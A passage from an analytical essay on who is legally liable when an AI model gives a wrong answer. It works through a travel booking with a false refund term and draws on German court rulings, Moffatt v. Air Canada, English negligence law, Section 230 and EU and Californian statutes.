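The Berlin court's reasoning is of little use to the travel agency. The court distinguished Google from a hotel-review portal in a 2015 case. That portal combined reviews with its own booking offers, so it competed with the hotels for bookings. The agency also earns money when a traveller books, and it chose the booking tool itself. The 2015 case was only about whether the two sides were competitors, but the agency would still find it hard to present itself as a neutral search engine.

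### Appeals and related rulings

Google has announced plans to appeal the Munich judgment, which it says concerns "specific and narrow errors". The Munich and Berlin cases are both interim proceedings, which under German procedure can go as far as a higher regional court but not to the Federal Court of Justice. Other cases will therefore probably have to settle the disagreement.

*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* ("Google is liable for AI Mode"; Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the regional court in Aachen followed the Munich court's reasoning in an interim order about AI Mode on 24 September 2026. Google's AI had attributed another professor's suspension, criminal conviction and employment disputes to a doctor who had recently left a university hospital. The doctor wrote to Google the day he found out, but Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's warning also failed. The court also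 relied on Google's knowledge of the error, and observed that Google could have put the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have identified the claims as false.

A 12 May 2026 decision by the higher regional court in Hamm is closer to the travel agency's situation because the defendant was a deployer. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued a cosmetic clinic whose website chatbot had described its two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were not, and two of the other titles the chatbot gave them don't exist. The clinic argued that the chatbot acted autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that the firm had trained it only on the clinic's own texts, which were correct.

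The court held that the chatbot's answers were the clinic's own commercial conduct. It treated the chatbot as a technical means of talking to customers. It found good evidence that the clinic controlled the chatbot, because after the complaint the clinic had switched it off, had it instructed to answer neutrally about specialist titles, and added a word filter. A repair that shows a company takes complaints seriously can therefore also show that it could have prevented the error. The agency should still make such repairs, since leaving a known error in place would be worse.

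The Hamm court gave leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the decision was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno also cites 2025 rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg and sees German courts converging on the view that a company is responsible for what its AI tells the public. The trend is clear enough, but the rulings apply different statutes, and the Frankfurt court accepted such liability only in principle. None of the courts ordered a company to compensate a user for acting on a wrong answer.

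### When the assistant faithfully repeats a false source

In most of these cases, the sources didn't contain the false claim. The clinic's website never called its managers specialists, and the Aachen reports were about someone else. In the hotel example, however, the assistant accurately repeats the tool's false refund term, so the Munich court's main reason would not apply.

Part of the Munich judgment deals with claims that may have had a source. The overview accused the publishers of demanding payment twice, changing names, withholding digital content that customers had paid for, and ignoring enquiries. Google pointed to customer reviews and forum posts with similar complaints, but the court still banned the claims. Because they were damaging, Google had to prove them true, and anonymous reviews don't do that. Google also hadn't shown that it or its AI had checked them. And Google had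 made the claims its own by writing sentences that did not appear word for word in the reviews.

Assistants nearly always paraphrase, so this last reason could apply to most of what they repeat. On this reasoning, an accurate paraphrase of a false source can still be the company's own false statement. A direct quotation with the author's name might be treated differently, though the court didn't have to decide that.

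Other parts of the court's reasoning favour a company that reports its source correctly. The court expected Google to compare its overview with the underlying pages, and the false refund term would pass that comparison because the answer matches the tool's record. The gap in protection would also be smaller, since somebody else made the original claim and the injured person could sue them. The rule that made Google prove its claims applies to statements that damage a reputation, and "refundable" does not damage anyone's reputation.

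Suppose the booking tool instead wrongly reports that Hotel A has bedbugs, and the assistant tells a thousand travellers. Hotel A could apply the Munich reasoning almost unchanged against whoever is legally responsible for the assistant. The traveller who lost €420 needs a different kind of claim.

### Whom the traveller could ask for €420

The traveller has four possible defendants, and each has a reason to blame someone else:

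| Party | Why it might owe the money | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | Its listing offered a refundable room | It may never have entered that term |
| Booking company | It supplied the false term | It may have no contract with the traveller |
| Travel agency | Its assistant told the traveller the room was refundable | It may have had no reason to doubt the tool |
| Assistant's maker | Its model repeated the term without a warning | The model reported the result accurately, and the maker may have no dealings with the traveller |

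If Hotel A's staff typed in "refundable", the simplest claim may be against the hotel, because the traveller accepted the terms it advertised. If the booking company failed to update its record, the hotel can answer that it never offered a refund. The traveller could then argue that the booking company was negligent, but English and German law both restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties without a contract.

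The agency is the party the traveller knows. The best-known precedent for a claim against it is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) recounts that the airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees.

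The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal held that the passenger had no reason to know that one part of the airline's website was more accurate than another. The Munich court took a similar view of links. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) groups the decision with Hamm as an early sign that judges will apply ordinary liability standards to chatbots.

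The traveller's case is weaker than the passenger's in one respect. Air Canada's chatbot misreported a policy that the airline itself had written, whereas the travel agency received a false term from someone else. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. An agency that chose its tool carefully and tested it might meet that standard. A promise in the booking itself would help the traveller more. If the agency sold the room in its own name and confirmed it as refundable, the traveller can argue that the agency must honour that term regardless of where it came from.

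Contract terms that leave all the risk with the user don't necessarily defeat a user's claim over a wrong answer. A clause between a booking company and OpenAI can't take away rights from a traveller who never agreed to it. EU consumer law can invalidate unfair clauses in the terms the traveller did accept.

### Negligence in English law

These cases include no English ruling like Moffatt, but in 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, published a statement on how existing law would treat harm from AI. The statement isn't binding on courts. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, it suggests that judges can deal with such harm by extending existing rules step by step.

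An employer is often liable for an employee's mistakes even if the employer did nothing wrong. The taskforce thinks this rule can't apply to an AI tool, because the tool is not a person. A court would instead ask whether people were careless when they designed, tested or deployed the system. A wrong answer would not by itself prove negligence, since even a carefully run assistant will sometimes repeat an error.

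Liability for a false statement depends partly on whether the company or someone else made it. A business may imply that it has authorised the information on its website, including its chatbot's answers to customers. A court would then probably treat those answers as the business's own statements. But someone who simply passes on text as AI output, without any knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

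Printing "AI-generated" under every answer seems unlikely to bring an agency within that exception when the answer states a refund term. The agency offers the assistant as part of its service and takes payment on the basis of the answer, so it does more than pass on a text. The source notice described earlier, which marks the terms as Hotel A's own and unconfirmed, would give the agency a better argument because it shows what the agency does and doesn't vouch for.

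The agency's records would then become evidence. If it had checked past bookings and found the tool wrong about refunds for 1 room in 200, a court might accept that it was reasonable to keep using the tool. If it had found errors for 1 room in 20 and still displayed every term without a warning, the traveller would have a strong case. An agency that never counted errors could also be liable, because failing to test can itself be careless. The taskforce also thinks professionals could be negligent if they use unsuitable models or don't validate the output.

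The traveller also has to show that the loss would not have happened without the agency's carelessness. If a reasonable check meant asking the hotel, and the hotel would have repeated the wrong term, the claim could fail. The taskforce considers a developer or deployer unlikely to be liable when an outsider misuses an AI system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse. Companies have known about planted instructions since 2023, so an agency whose assistant follows one would struggle to argue that it had no reason to guard against them.

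### Section 230 and the American claims

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Lawyers disagree about whether an AI answer comes from the company that runs the model or from the sources the model draws on.

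Schneier and Sanders contrast a phone company, which carries whatever callers say, with a newspaper, which chooses and edits its words and is liable for them. They liken AI Overviews to the newspaper because the AI rewrites other people's material. On this view, Google helps create the text and so loses its protection from liability.

The opposing view is that a summary is a longer search preview. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court protected Google from liability after a preview ran together text about two court cases and made a man look like a sex offender. But Google's software had only selected and shortened other people's words, whereas a language model writes new sentences.

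Under US law, a company has little claim to protection if its assistant invents a refund term, because the assistant created it. The company has a much better claim if the assistant copies "refundable" from the booking tool, because another company supplied the information. US law could therefore treat faithful repetition more leniently than the Munich court did. The protection may still not cover the agency's own promises. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), another federal appeals court let a woman sue over Yahoo's promise to remove harmful profiles, because that claim didn't treat the company as a publisher. A traveller could argue that the agency likewise promised a refundable booking.

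Two North American lawsuits test Google's liability for false AI Overviews. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued in 2025 after an overview wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued in Ontario because an overview falsely identified him as a sex offender, and that case was still under way in June 2026. Section 230 is US law and does not decide the Canadian case. Unlike the German publishers, both plaintiffs want money, but they too are suing over their reputations, so even a victory would answer only part of the traveller's question.

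### What new statutes add

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly includes software. A component can be software or a connected digital service that the product needs for one of its functions. A booking tool might therefore count as a component if the assistant's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. If a component within that manufacturer's control makes the product defective, the injured person can claim from either the product's manufacturer or the component's.

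The directive won't help the traveller recover €420 because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, information is not a product, so it is doubtful that a false refund term counts as a defect. The directive would be much more relevant if a fault in the booking tool wiped the traveller's holiday photos. It doesn't prevent a separate claim under contract or national law.

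Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that supplies tools or components for a high-risk AI system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are mostly exempt. The duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but recommending hotels would not normally count. The agency therefore has to get the same promises through its contract with the booking company.

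The AI Act doesn't give the traveller a claim for compensation either. The Munich court found that the Act only lets people like the publishers complain to a regulator, in addition to any remedies they already have. The court described Google as the "provider" of the AI under the Act, but based its order on ordinary German civil law.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada and the German clinic both tried versions of that argument. The law creates no new claim, and a company can still argue that it did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. An agency sued in California could therefore point to the booking company's false record, but couldn't simply blame the assistant.

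### Holding the deployer or the maker responsible

Schneier and Sanders want the law to treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company would be responsible for mistakes in summaries written by people it hired, and it is bound by contracts its human agents sign. If using software removed that responsibility, companies would have a reason to replace careful staff with error-prone software. They accept that some products, such as AI lawyers and doctors, might not be viable under this rule, but they think a company that won't take responsibility for its agents' statements doesn't deserve people's time or money.

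They also stress scale. From an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year, they calculate that 16,000 summaries are wrong every second. This assumes that every search produces an AI Overview. Only about 14% did in Xu and colleagues' study of trending searches, which would lower the figure to around 2,200 a second. That is still a lot of errors, though most of them harm nobody.

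The comparison with human staff works well when the assistant misreads a correct result, but it is less decisive when the result is false. Suppose the booking company's screen wrongly shows "refundable" and an employee at the agency tells the traveller so. The agency is liable for the employee's carelessness, but the employee may not have been careless. If the law treated the assistant the same way, the traveller would face the same difficulty, unless the law also made the agency guarantee the facts it repeats.

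The practical argument for such a guarantee is that the agency selected the tool, can negotiate with its provider and can spread the cost over thousands of bookings, while the traveller can do none of this. But a small agency may end up paying for a large booking company's errors if that company refuses to reimburse it. Some deployers would also stop giving refund terms, or hide them behind warnings, and travellers would lose useful information that is usually correct.

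Responsibility could instead fall on the assistant's maker, which trains the model and can reduce how often it repeats falsehoods. This makes sense for Google's AI Overviews, where one company runs the model, the search and the display. It fits the hotel case less well because the maker never chose the booking company and may not know that the agency uses it. The maker's share should be larger if its model received evidence that the refund term was wrong and did not account for it.

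### Liability after notice, and shared liability

Grünecker prefers to treat companies that summarise other people's content more like intermediaries. An AI system generates a new text for every query, so no one can review each text in advance. If a company were liable for every text, it might suppress accurate but unflattering information. A duty to investigate once somebody complains would avoid this, and the company would know which statement to check.

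Grünecker also cites an EU code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which doesn't treat the makers of general-purpose models as authors of every output. This is weak support, because a code on transparency doesn't need to cover liability for false statements.

A notice rule can work for someone whose reputation is at stake, because that person can complain and the company can then prevent further harm. This depends on the company taking the complaint seriously, and Google's handling of the Munich and Aachen complaints is not encouraging. The rule works badly for users who rely on an answer, such as the traveller who discovers that the refund term is false only when the hotel refuses to pay. If twenty travellers lose €420 each before anyone reports the error, a rule under which liability begins with the first complaint protects later travellers but leaves these twenty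 with €8,400 in losses.

SKW Schwarz, another law firm, reads the Munich and Berlin decisions to mean that a company's protection depends largely on whether people understand the output as the company's own statement. A deployer can influence this by showing clearly who supplied each fact. But if liability depended only on presentation, a company could limit its liability by adding a label and changing nothing else. It is fairer to base liability on what each company controls. The booking company decides how often hotels must confirm their terms, the agency decides whether to check those terms before taking payment, and the model's maker decides how to train it to handle contradictions.

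Those different kinds of control support shared liability. The traveller could claim the full €420 from the agency, and the agency could recover some or all of it from whoever caused the error. The traveller would not have to find out which company's database was wrong, and the booking company would still have a reason to correct errors in its own. The agency would carry the risk that the booking company can't or won't pay.

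Such a rule would also have to cover cases where everyone was reasonably careful. Under ordinary negligence law, the traveller would bear the loss. For refund terms, the better rule is to make the agency bear it, because the agency took the payment and can more easily insure against a small, predictable number of errors. The case for making the provider bear the loss is weaker when a free assistant answers a general question from a web search, since the provider has sold the user nothing and can't foresee how much money might depend on the answer.
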